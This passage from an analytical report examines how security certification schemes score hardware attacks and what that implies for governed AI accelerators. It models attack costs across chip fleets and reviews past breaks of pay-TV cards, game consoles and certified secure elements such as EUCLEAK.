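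The general method also treats long attacks differently, adding points for each additional month up to six. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, compares the two methods in slides (O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). An attack of over six months earns 19 points for time under the general method. In the smartcard table, time can earn at most 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. A total from one method therefore means little on the other's scale. According to Common Criteria, the general values are also "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

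PSA Certified takes its points from the smartcard table but leaves out open samples, and its pass marks are lower. A chip must resist every attack that scores up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3, and 24 at Level 4. The 22-point attack would make a chip fail at Level 4 but would be out of scope at Levels 2 and 3. A chip could pass Level 4 with a known 25-point weakness, but it would fail AVA_VAN.5.

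PSA Certified fixes the laboratory's time, so the laboratory may again extrapolate from partial tests. But it must actually carry out any attack that appears to be just above the pass mark. The scheme's scores also include no points for getting hostile code onto the less protected part of a chip, because GlobalPlatform assumes that attackers can always do this. The assumption fits governed chips well, since their owners run whatever code they like on them.

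O'Donoghue thinks people use the smartcard table for chips it was never meant for. Smartcards run simple software, so the table focuses on physical attacks, whereas more complex chips often face remote attacks through software. He cites an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip, which combined four vulnerabilities. Each scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, and he says the method does not really consider attacks with several parts.

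Adding the four scores would not solve this. GlobalPlatform advises rating the combined attack factor by factor, because one expert can carry out several steps, and two steps of two days each still take less than a week. But the score then soon reaches a maximum. With public information, few samples and standard equipment, a single expert's work can score at most 12 points for identification, whether the attack needs four vulnerabilities or forty. An AI accelerator runs far more software than a bank card, so this weakness of the table would matter for a governed chip.

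### Is version 2 in force, and would it cover an AI chip?

Version 2 is legally in force in the EU. The document carries a February 2025 notice that it is not yet binding, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has since added it to the scheme's list of applicable documents. The regulation took effect on 29 December 2025. Certifications started on or after that date must use version 2, as must reassessments of older certificates. Those already under way could continue with the earlier version. The web page for ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) now lists version 2 as applicable and version 1.2 as archived.

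France used the scheme to certify smartcard-type products in March and June 2026, according to records on sec-certs. Each certificate is valid for five years.

It is less clear which table evaluators would apply to a governed AI chip. The smartcard table would naturally suit a small security chip on the accelerator's board, or perhaps a security block inside the accelerator. The EU scheme has a separate category, "hardware devices with security boxes", for equipment in protective enclosures, such as payment terminals and the security modules that banks use. This category has its own rating document. An earlier version, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), scores the window of opportunity as well as samples. An accelerator sealed in a tamper-detecting enclosure might fall into this category, and its score would not be directly comparable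 with a smartcard's.

The regulation also recommends protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements for a type of product. They cover passports, payment terminals, tachographs and several kinds of security chip, but not AI accelerators. Until someone writes a profile for AI accelerators, each chipmaker that seeks a certificate will decide for itself which attacks on its usage licence, location check or meter the laboratory has to consider.

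## Does breaking one chip break them all?

Whether breaking one chip breaks them all depends on what the attacker gains from the first break. A stolen master key or a reusable software exploit works on every chip of the same type at almost no further cost, which makes it a break-once-run-anywhere attack. An attacker who has only a technique for cutting into silicon must repeat it on each chip, and may ruin the chip in the process.

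### The average cost per chip

An attacker who unlocks N chips pays F once and c for every chip, so the total is F + cN. Dividing by N gives the average cost per chip:

F/N + c

Take an invented case in which the first break costs $200 million and each further chip costs $3,000:

| Fleet size (N) | F/N | c | Average cost per chip | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 | $230 million |
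| 100,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $500 million |
| 1,000,000 | $200 | $3,000 | $3,200 | $3.2 billion |

Doubling F to $400 million would add $20,000 per chip for the attacker with 10,000 chips, but only $200 for the attacker with a million. Doubling c would add $3,000 per chip for both. The cost of attacking a large fleet therefore depends mostly on c. A design that is extremely hard to break once but easy to break again protects well against a thief with few chips but poorly against a state with a large fleet.

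Ruined chips can make up most of c, the cost per unlocked chip. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000, each attempt takes $1,000 of labour and machine time, and one attempt in five destroys the chip. To unlock four chips, the attacker makes five attempts for $5,000 and loses one $30,000 chip. The total is $35,000, or $8,750 per unlocked chip, of which $1,250 is for labour and machine time.

The formula simplifies by treating F and c as fixed. In practice, c may fall as technicians get faster, or rise once the attacker runs out of trained people and has to bid for more. The attacker may also have to pay F more than once. If the 100,000 chips came in four versions, and each version needed its own $200 million break, the average cost per chip would be $11,000 instead of $5,000.

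### What the attacker can reuse

The results of a first break differ in how much carries over to the next chip:

| Result of the first break | Cost to repeat (c) | Remedy for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| A key that all the chips share, or the authority's signing key | Close to zero | A new key, if the chips can accept one |
| A flaw in unchangeable boot code | Usually small | None |
| A flaw in updatable firmware | Small until the owner installs a patch | A patch |
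| A way to extract a key that is unique to each chip | The cost of another extraction | Refusing to trust the extracted key, once someone notices |
| A way to alter the silicon | Large, including ruined chips | None for the altered chips |

Boot code is the first program a chip runs when it powers on. Manufacturers often build it permanently into the silicon so that an attacker can't replace it, but this makes any mistake in it permanent too.

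Patches may help less with governed chips than with ordinary products, because an owner who is exploiting a flaw has no reason to install the update that fixes it. Some chips have rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as refusing to run firmware older than a version number stored in secure memory. This prevents owners from returning to a flawed version after updating, but doesn't force them to update. A regulator could refuse to renew the usage licence of a chip with old firmware. That would work against a flaw that lets the owner falsify a meter, for example, but not against one that lets the chip run without a licence.

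Ansari's doubts about invasive attacks apply when the attacker has to edit or probe every chip. An invasive attack on one chip can still make the rest cheap to attack if it exposes a shared key or lets the attacker read out the boot code and find a mistake in it. The laboratory work then counts toward F, and c is the cost of using the key or exploit.

### How Common Criteria scores a master key

The smartcard table scores identification and exploitation separately because of the same distinction. According to ENISA, organisations that rely on smartcard certificates need to know both what it takes to demonstrate an attack and what it takes to carry it out once, for example, someone has published a script on the internet. Merle, writing for the group that drew up the table, says in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the industry also wanted its own table because powerful attacks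 on smartcards are not necessarily costly.

Under ENISA's rule for master keys, the exploitation phase generally earns no points if the identification phase compromises a secret key common to all the products, because the script already contains the key. ENISA's example is a master key that the attacker reads out of a chip's permanent memory and unscrambles.

Under this rule, the 22-point attack would score only 13 if the expert's six weeks of work had revealed a master key. The 13 points for identification would remain, but the technician's 9 would disappear. The expert's work and the laboratory equipment are the same in both versions, and only the arrangement of the keys differs. A score of 13 is in the lowest band, "no rating", so the chip would fail at every AVA_VAN level.

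It would be hard for a chip with a master key to reach AVA_VAN.5. An attack might take experts in several fields more than four months, over 100 samples and several bespoke machines. If it needs only public information, it scores 23 points for identification, or slightly more if the chip's package is hard to remove. To reach the required 31 points, the attack would have to depend on something the maker guards closely, such as design data or open samples.

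Shared keys also make slow attacks worthwhile, since blocking one lost card doesn't stop an attacker from using a key that works across the whole system. ENISA accepts that an attack on such a key may succeed even if it takes a year.

### Pay-TV cards

Satellite broadcasters learned in the 1990s that relying on a shared secret can be expensive. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson recalls a smartcard salesman telling him in 1986 that the cards were secure because the machinery to make one cost $20 million. But pirates didn't have to manufacture the same card, because they could copy its software and keys onto another processor.

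Pay-TV pirates sometimes didn't have to open a card. In VideoCrypt, a system that the British broadcaster BSkyB used, every card tuned to the same channel gave identical answers to the decoder. The owner of one genuine card could record the answers for a programme and publish them on a web page, and people without a card could use them to unscramble their own recordings. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes this as common practice.

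Illegal DirecTV cards sold for about $325 to $425 each in the United States in the late 1990s, according to the Department of Justice. Undercover agents who ran a fake pirate business sold 3,577 of them, mostly to dealers, and took in more than $516,000. By the time of a later replacement programme, described in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, genuine cards cost DirecTV less than $10 each. Because pirate cards probably cost far less than they sold for, pirates could afford a large F, and by the late 1990s some were hiring commercial reverse-engineering laboratories. Kuhn's rule of thumb is that pirates will reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a chance to make a million dollars from it. At $325 a card, about 3,100 sales would bring in that much revenue.

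Broadcasters responded by making the pirates pay part of F again. They put spare keys or algorithms on each card and switched to them over the air when counterfeits appeared, which cut off the pirates' customers until someone repeated the attack. This worked until attackers learned to read a card's whole memory, including the spare keys. In January 2001 DirecTV broadcast a signal that destroyed thousands of hacked cards in one night, according to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001).

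EchoStar, a rival broadcaster, replaced more than 9 million cards in 2003, at a stated cost of $93 million, or about $10 each. It alleged in a lawsuit that two web postings in December 2000 had compromised 7.6 million cards and made a complete replacement unavoidable (Next TV's *EchoStar Piracy Trial Against Murdoch Unit Kicks Off*). Its lawyers put the lost revenue at $900 million, according to Dark Reading's *Satellite TV drama unfolds in lawsuit over piracy*. These figures come from a company seeking damages, and the jury awarded it only $1,500, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. Still, if the allegation about the postings is right, publishing the codes cost almost nothing and affected millions of cards.

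Neither remedy would work well for governed chips. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, and smugglers would not send theirs back. DirecTV could reach the hacked cards because they were useless without its broadcasts, but an accelerator whose owner has disabled the lock can keep computing without receiving anything from outside.

### Two consoles with permanent flaws

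The Nintendo Switch, a games console launched in March 2017, runs on Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot code that let owners run any software they liked. By then, Nintendo had shipped around 15 million consoles, all of them vulnerable, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. Katherine Temkin, one of the discoverers, said the factory could make small corrections to the boot code, but nobody could patch a chip after it had left (SiliconANGLE (2018)). MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust* also concludes that only newly made consoles could get a fix.

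F seems to have been modest. TechRadar's *Every Nintendo Switch is now hackable and the problem can't be patched* noted that Temkin and a group called fail0verflow each released very similar exploits, which suggests that small teams could find the flaw. Even a large F would have added little to the cost per console, because there were so many consoles. Research costing $5 million would have come to 33 cents for each one already sold.

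A piracy group called Team Xecuter sold a kit that exploited the weakness. It began work on a Switch product as soon as the console went on sale, and the kit included the small tool that buyers needed to get past the console's protection. The group's devices for various consoles brought in tens of millions of dollars, according to the National Intellectual Property Rights Coordination Center (2022), a US government body. The group had just over a dozen members, some of whom found the vulnerabilities while others manufactured or sold the devices (US Department of Justice, *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*). Customers could exploit the vulnerabilities without any of the skill the developers needed to identify them.

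Nintendo eventually released revised hardware. Its lawyer said this had taken "countless hours of engineering" and changes to its worldwide manufacturing (Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo says it released new Switch hardware to combat hacking*). The revision did not fix the consoles Nintendo had already sold. A similar mistake in the boot code of an AI accelerator could leave a whole generation of chips vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

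But a permanent flaw doesn't always make c small. Microsoft's Xbox One resisted attack for twelve years, until Markus Gaasedelen presented a complete break of the original model in March 2026. His fault-injection attack targets the boot code, so Microsoft cannot patch it either (Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026)). Unlike the Switch exploit, it requires two precisely timed voltage disturbances on each console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. Someone might make it easier to repeat, as pirates have done with other attacks, but for now the effort per console limits its spread.

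A leaked key may also be only a step towards a break. Someone allegedly published PlayStation 5 boot keys that Sony cannot change in existing consoles. The keys do not unlock a console by themselves, but they let attackers try to decrypt and study its start-up code, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*. The leak therefore lowers F for the next attackers, but c depends on what they find.

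### How designers can raise the cost of each further chip

Designers can give every chip its own key, so that opening one chip reveals nothing about the next. This was difficult for pay-TV operators because one broadcast had to reach everybody. Kuhn proposed a compromise in which 300 keys are arranged in ten rows of 30 and each card holds one key from each row. If pirates open 20 cards, they learn about 49% of the keys in each row on average. The broadcaster has to replace a genuine card only if the pirates know all ten of its keys, and the chance of that is 0.49^10, or about 0.08%. By the same formula, pirates who opened 100 cards would force the broadcaster to replace about 71% of genuine cards.

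Governed chips can have fully separate keys, since a regulator can communicate with each one individually. The attacker then has to extract a key from every chip, but can use the same method each time. If that method is quick, c might be quite low. However, chips that work together have to share some temporary keys. In a networking scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, each chip gives the key for its outgoing data to every chip that receives the data. An attacker who compromised one chip could therefore read or forge data from the chips that send to it.

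Petrie's main off-switch design instead stores no secrets on the chip, so the whole fleet depends on the authority's private key staying secret. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a fleet of a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 chips.

Petrie would build the public key used to check licences into the circuit itself, to reduce the risk that someone configures it wrongly. But if thieves stole the matching private key, nobody could replace the public key in chips already sold. A mathematical weakness in the signature method would be just as damaging. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of security block that rely on different methods, but some of these would store secrets on the chip again.

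Many independent checks can make physical attacks wasteful, because each alteration risks ruining the chip. Suppose a chip has 10,000 security blocks, the attacker has to disable just over half of them, and each alteration has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the chip. Fewer than 1% of chips would survive, so the attacker would use up about 150 chips for each one that worked. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost roughly $4.5 million, excluding labour.

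That calculation assumes the attacker must defeat the blocks one by one. If all 10,000 share the same logical mistake, one exploit may work on every block of every chip. An attacker might also find a route through the chip that no block guards, and Petrie recommends auditing the layout for such routes. Ansari points out that blocks spread across a chip also lack a single protective boundary. One monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to harden physically, but it creates a single point of failure.

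Even with good key management, a single leak of readable firmware can defeat the protection if tampering disables the chip only by making its encrypted firmware unreadable. The Xbox One attack is laborious to repeat on each console, but it gives access to the security processor, so an attacker can decrypt the firmware and then copy the file at no cost. Petrie and Aarne mention tuned coefficients as an alternative to firmware. If these settings differed from chip to chip, a leaked set would unlock only one chip, but an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could work out the settings for the others.

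## Why do the ratings stop short of states?

A state can afford an expensive first break and may have a large fleet of chips to spread the cost over. Common Criteria scores are least useful for judging this kind of attacker, because the rating table stops distinguishing between attacks at about the level where a well-funded national programme would start.

### Where the scale runs out

Under ENISA's guidance, a tool that costs more than €200,000 counts as bespoke, whether the price is €250,000 or €25 million. Needing several types of bespoke tool adds two points in each phase, and there is no higher level. Points for time stop rising after four months. Points for expertise stop at experts in several fields, a level that two people could meet. An attack that uses only public information can therefore score at most 53 points (slightly more if the chip's package is hard to remove), however many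 years, people and laboratories it takes. It can be rated higher only if evaluators call it "not practical".

Even below 53, most differences between totals don't show up in the rating, because every total of 31 or more is rated High. A chip whose easiest attack scores 32 and a chip whose easiest attack scores 50 both pass AVA_VAN.5.

Take a state laboratory that needs over a month, more than 100 samples, experts in several fields and several expensive machines to work out an attack. Repeating it on another chip takes the same kinds of experts and machines up to a month:

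| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 7 | Experts in several fields: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | More than 100: 3 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Several bespoke types: 7 | Several bespoke types: 8 |
| **Total** | **22** | **20** |

The sum is 42, which is 11 more than the chip needs. If this is the easiest attack, the chip passes at the highest level.

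A state could easily pay for the first break. At invented but plausible prices, twelve experts would cost $0.9 million for three months (at $300,000 a year each), 150 accelerators $4.5 million (at $30,000 each), and three machines $6 million (at $2 million each). F is then $11.4 million, or $5.4 million for a laboratory that already owns the machines.

However, if four of those experts need three weeks to repeat the attack on each further chip, their labour alone costs about $69,000 per chip, more than twice the price of the accelerator. In this case, the High rating is a fair guide to the risk of large-scale unlocking.

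The rating is a much worse guide if the laboratory finds an attack that is easier to repeat. The technician in the earlier 22-point example needed a €100,000 workstation and an afternoon per chip, which scored 9 points for exploitation. Adding these to the state laboratory's 22 points for identification gives 31, so this chip also passes AVA_VAN.5. Spread over 10,000 chips, the $11.4 million first break costs $1,140 per chip, and c might be a few hundred dollars if the attack rarely ruins a chip. The two chips would have the same AVA_VAN level, although a state could unlock a fleet of this chip for a small fraction of the fleet's price and would lose money unlocking a fleet of the other.

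The cut-off at 31 makes more sense given the attacker evaluators have had in mind. In the conference slides *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, Slegers (2017) headed one scoring table "Beyond limit of the attacker (31 points)?" and another "Beyond time limit of the attacker (>3 months)?" In the second table, an attack that takes too long to work out gets an infinite score. ENISA's general limit of three to five years is less strict. By Slegers's count, smartcards made up 52% of all Common Criteria certificates from 1999 to 2017, but 98% of those listed at AVA_VAN.5, the top of the scale.

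### Can a chipmaker keep its secrets from a state?

An attack scores extra points if it requires information that the maker guards, up to 9 for design data known to only a few people. If the 22-point attack had required such data, it would have scored 31 and the chip would have passed AVA_VAN.5. But a state that had already stolen the data would only have to do the work rated at the original 22 points.

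ENISA awards so many points because, it argues, modern chip designs are huge databases that make sense only with the maker's own tools. Extracting useful data would take so long that someone would probably notice, even if an insider helped. ENISA considers it "not practical" to obtain information that exists only on the most secure computer systems, so any attack that requires such information automatically counts as High.

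Audits of the maker's sites support these assumptions, which may well hold against a criminal gang but are less reliable against an intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

A state may also have a role in making the chip. ENISA counts a subcontractor that produces the masks for printing the circuits as part of the developer's own organisation. Evaluators check how well that subcontractor protects the design, but a government with influence over it might not need to steal anything. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the enclosure's design towards one vulnerable to a particular laser attack. They think such weaknesses could be very hard to rule out.

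Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by compromising the supply chain than by attacking finished chips in a laboratory. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture could be present in a whole production run, and c would then be close to zero. The attack potential score would not reflect this unless the evaluators happened to find the backdoor.

Petrie and Aarne suggest an open-source monitoring processor as one defence, so that outsiders can look for backdoors and compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. But ENISA would class an open design as public or at most restricted, which earns no more than 2 points in each phase. Openness would therefore reassure the parties to a treaty but make a high score harder to reach. However, a high score for an open design is better evidence that the chip would resist a state, because the score does not depend on secrets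 that spies could steal.

### How many chips can a state afford to ruin?

The limits on samples also assume an attacker with less money than a state. For a chip produced in the millions, an attack counts as "not practical" if it takes at least 2,000 samples to develop or at least 500 to repeat.

A criminal might find it hard to collect two thousand bank cards without anyone noticing, but the same number of accelerators is less than 0.5% of the 450,000 that, by one estimate, smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. A state that already owns the chips doesn't have to acquire them.

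A state with 100,000 accelerators might ruin 2,500 of them while looking for a master key. At $30,000 each, the lost chips would be worth $75 million, or about $770 for each of the 97,500 that remain, which is cheap if the key works on all of them. But under the sample rule, the chip would still get a High rating against this attack, because the research needed more than 2,000 samples.

The exploitation limit errs in the other direction. It would still count an attack as practical if the attack used up 499 chips, worth about $15 million, for each one it unlocked. Someone who wanted computing power would give up long before losing that much hardware.

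### RAND's attacker tiers

RAND's report is about protecting AI model weights from theft, and unlike the Common Criteria table, it explicitly includes state attackers. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories by the attackers' resources and skills. The middle category includes attacks by hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The highest, OC5, is for top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND describes these as comparable to the work of about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. They can also use infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades.

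The first break would cost $11.4 million, a little over 1% of an OC5 budget. Even with the cost of the 2,500 ruined accelerators included, more than $900 million would be left.

OC5 also includes skills that have no obvious place in the Common Criteria table. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says such organisations employ saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human intelligence agents alongside hackers. ENISA's examples of expertise are all technical, such as cryptography, fault injection and reverse engineering. Stealing the design can earn points under knowledge, but a state would plan the theft and the laboratory work as one operation.

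RAND is also sceptical of putting a price on an attack, as in the claim that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. A state with existing tools and staff may pay far less for its next attack, because it can reuse a capability it has already paid to develop. For governed chips, F therefore depends on the attacker's history. A country that has spent years taking apart earlier accelerators starts with trained people, working machines and perhaps most of a method.

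ENISA partly allows for this by counting the effort of inventing a new type of attack towards scores only until a date that the certification authorities set. After that, evaluators assume that attackers already have the technique. But evaluators can do this only for techniques they know about, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

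The tiers are a limited guide to governed chips because they describe thieves who may need only one success, not owners with thousands of chips to unlock. RAND's team also asked experts how feasible 38 attack methods would be for each category of attacker. The experts' answers varied widely on physical access attacks, which include breaking through hardware protections, and the experts agreed much less about the two most capable categories than about the other three. A budget of $1 billion is therefore a useful measure of what a state might spend, but not an estimate of what breaking governed chips would cost.

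Ansari's scale is simpler, with separate tiers for companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. For the first two, the goal is that breaking the chip should cost more than complying with the rules. For states, Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence inspectors can find, which doesn't help if a state no longer cares about being caught.

### Military anti-tamper programmes

Armed forces have faced a similar problem for longer, because enemies can capture weapons and allies can take apart the ones they buy. The US Department of Defense has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999. Its techniques include encrypting software and coating components so that removing them causes damage. According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, these techniques are meant to delay exploitation.

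According to AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper*, a guide to defence procurement, each programme's protection plan must state how long the protection should delay an attacker. A required delay is closer to the time to break than a points score is. But the plans guard against a different kind of loss. A single captured missile can reveal its design, so the plans are concerned with the time to the first successful attack, and the cost of repeating it on thousands of missiles hardly matters.

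The auditors found that four of five department programmes with experience of choosing anti-tamper measures had trouble deciding how much protection was enough. Managers had no model for comparing the strength of different measures and no tool for estimating their cost. The Missile Defense Agency had built a risk model, but other parts of the department thought it too long and complex to use.

Estimates of the attacker's abilities were no more reliable. Some programmes received contradictory intelligence assessments, typically about how well foreign countries could reverse-engineer American technology. GAO pointed out that underestimating this ability leaves the technology exposed, while overestimating it leads to more protection than the programme needs. One programme waited six to nine months for an assessment. These programmes had access to secret intelligence, so a civilian regulator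 would probably struggle at least as much to estimate a foreign state's F and c.

The audit is almost 19 years old, and the department may have solved some of these problems since. At the time of the audit, the department was drafting classified guidelines to help programmes judge roughly how much protection they needed and estimate its cost. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of government projects with more advanced defences than any on the market. They suggest that governments with access to classified work may be better placed to assess whether an enclosure could withstand an open attack by a state.

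### What holds a state back?

Nobody designed the ratings to cover state attackers. ENISA's examples are about lost cards, fraud and rival criminal groups. It is reasonable to stop counting at a few months and a few expensive machines for those cases, because a criminal who needs more than that will usually look for an easier target. Slegers describes the aim in his slides as "separating weak from strong". A common table does that quite well because different laboratories can score different products by the same rules. A governed chip that failed AVA_VAN.3 would be a bad choice against any attacker, including a state.

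States have limits too. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most highly resourced operations. The United States carried out 231 cyber operations of all kinds in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. The people who could break a governed chip might also be needed for work on foreign weapons or communications, and a $1 billion budget does not immediately produce more people with those skills. ENISA notes that only a few experienced experts can operate the most advanced chip-analysis tools, and that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market.

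The need for secrecy also slows a state that cheats on a treaty. Petrie and Aarne rely partly on this effect. They compare it to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say never had perfect verification but did make secret violations more costly.

These limits matter most for a state that is only moderately interested, and much less for one that makes AI compute a national priority. A state that openly breaks a treaty also no longer needs secrecy. The 42-point attack needs a dozen experts and three machines, which a major power could find without giving up much else.

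Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they base this on public literature rather than a test, and they say the same literature makes these enclosures look very difficult to get past. They think states can probably succeed partly because hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. A state also has good ways of finding out the details that makers keep secret.

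The ratings leave open the cost of defeating each further enclosure, which could decide whether unlocking a fleet is worthwhile. At $1,000 per enclosure, unlocking 100,000 accelerators would cost $100 million on top of the cost of the first break. At $50,000, it would cost $5 billion, $2 billion more than buying the accelerators at $30,000 each.

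## How have certified products held up?

Certified security chips have failed several times, and the published attacks were by small teams rather than states. Most of these attacks were on secure elements, the small chips in bank cards, passports and login tokens that are designed to keep keys secret even from someone who has the chip. Secure elements undergo the toughest evaluations available, so their record is the best public evidence of how much protection a high rating provides.

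| Case | Certificate | What the attacker needed | Time to attack one target | How long the flaw went unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 card (2001) | FIPS Level 4 for the hardware | An insider's permissions and a circuit board costing about $1,000 | Under half an hour with the card, then about two days of computing | About three years |
| Tarnovsky's break of an Infineon chip (2010) | Common Criteria | A laboratory for probing silicon | About six months for the first chip | Not clear |
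| ROCA (2017) | Common Criteria | A public key and rented computers | 140 processor-years of computing | At least five years |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 | The timing of thousands of signatures | Minutes to hours | At least a year |
| Google's Titan key (2021) | Common Criteria | Equipment for measuring a chip's radio emissions | Ten hours with the key, then six of computing | About ten years |
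| EUCLEAK (2024) | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | Similar equipment, worth €10,000 to €40,000 | A few minutes with the chip, then up to a day of computing | 14 years |

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that 80 evaluations missed

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French security company, showed how to copy the YubiKey 5, a widely used login token. The token contains a secure element from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. The flaw was in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its chips, so it affected many other products too (Roche 2024, *EUCLEAK*). Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of chips with this library between 2010 and 2024. The trusted platform modules (TPMs), which hold keys in PCs and servers, were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4, and the rest at AVA_VAN.5.

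EUCLEAK is a side-channel attack. The signatures it targets each use a fresh random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent key. Infineon's code took slightly longer to process some numbers than others, and an attacker could detect these timing differences from the chip's radio emissions.

The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he is confident the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker has to open the token's plastic case and then needs only a few minutes of measurements. The calculation then took about 24 hours, and Roche thinks more work on the software would bring it below one hour. The attacker gets the key for one account on one token, and may still need the user's password.

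Working out the attack took far longer, stretching over two years with long pauses. A first version failed, and Roche gave up in the summer of 2023 before starting again in early 2024. If he had worked on it full-time for two years at $300,000 a year and bought all the equipment, F would be about $650,000, or $65 per chip for an attacker with 10,000 chips. Repeating the attack might cost at most a few hundred dollars per chip, since each chip needs a short bench session and up to a day of computing.

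A similar flaw would matter for a governed chip that signs its location replies or meter readings, but not for Petrie's off-switch, because it has no secret key on the chip.

#### What would EUCLEAK have scored?

The YubiKey was hard to study because Roche could not choose or read its keys. So he bought a cheap smartcard from another company, Feitian, with a similar Infineon chip that could run his own programs. Common Criteria would class this card as an open sample, but it would add no points to the attack's score because anyone could buy it.

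The published facts suggest roughly the following score, which is an illustration and not an official rating:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months: 6 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
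| Open samples | Public: 0 | – |
| **Total** | **14** | **10** |

The sum is 24, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3 but well short of the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Even if the attack needed experts in several fields for both phases, it would score only 30. So if a laboratory had found the attack, the chips would probably have failed the level they passed. The scoring table worked well enough in this case, and the certificates were wrong because nobody had found the attack.

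### What a second team needed

In late 2024, engineers at the security company NCC Group were asked to reproduce EUCLEAK and had two weeks to do it. They could not get a commercial probe in time, so they made one from thin cable and housed it in copper tube salvaged from a discarded heating part. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes several other improvisations, including a home-made delay circuit to work around an oscilloscope fault.

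The team captured the signal and could make out the features that leak the key, but ran out of time before it could improve the measurements and do the processing needed to recover a key. Kondziela's web announcement says that NCC Group managed to "successfully replicate this attack", but the full write-up supports that claim only for the measurements, not for key recovery.

Even so, two weeks is a short time to get that far. Roche's paper saved the team most of the two years of research. The work needed to set up a working laboratory from a published method is a separate quantity from F and c. A second state would still have to do this work if it read or stole the first one's results, and for EUCLEAK it looks like weeks or months for a small team. Kondziela expects the same equipment to work on other targets, probably with less trouble, because he considers the Infineon chip one of the hardest.

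### What happened to the certificates?

Roche told Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the French and German authorities about the flaw in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and released the new firmware in May. But owners cannot update the firmware on a YubiKey, so the older tokens remain vulnerable. Yubico considered the risk low and said it would decide about replacements case by case. Early customer reports in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* suggested that it was turning individuals down.

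Infineon had a working patch by late July. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had certified many of the chips, then issued three new certificates for TPMs with patched firmware. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the BSI was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips and libraries.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a set of conference slides from March 2025, shows twelve new certificates. Three were for the patched TPMs. The other nine were for chips at AVA_VAN.5, all of which Roche labelled "Vulnerable ECC Library". The slides list fixed versions of the library for the newer chip families but none for the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip.

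Certification bodies can handle an affected library in different ways. One 2024 recertification, recorded in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, replaced an affected version with a fixed one. But the following July, BSI (2025) certified another group of Infineon chips with four versions of the library, three of which Roche lists as affected. That certificate is at EAL6 augmented and runs until July 2030.

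This is not necessarily a mistake. BSI found that no attack with High attack potential succeeded, "provided that all measures required by the developer are applied". The manuals for the three older versions date from August 2024, four months after Roche's warning, so Infineon may have added instructions that avoid the weakness. But Infineon gives the manuals only to its customers. Someone who buys a finished product would have to ask its maker which version it contains and whether the maker followed the manual.

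Public records often do not show whether a certificate ended because someone broke the product's security. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, found 43 Common Criteria certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests that someone cut them short. The records did not give the reasons, and only two of the 43 products had a publicly listed vulnerability. A regulator that relied on certificates for governed chips would need its own way to learn about breaks.

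### Five earlier breaks

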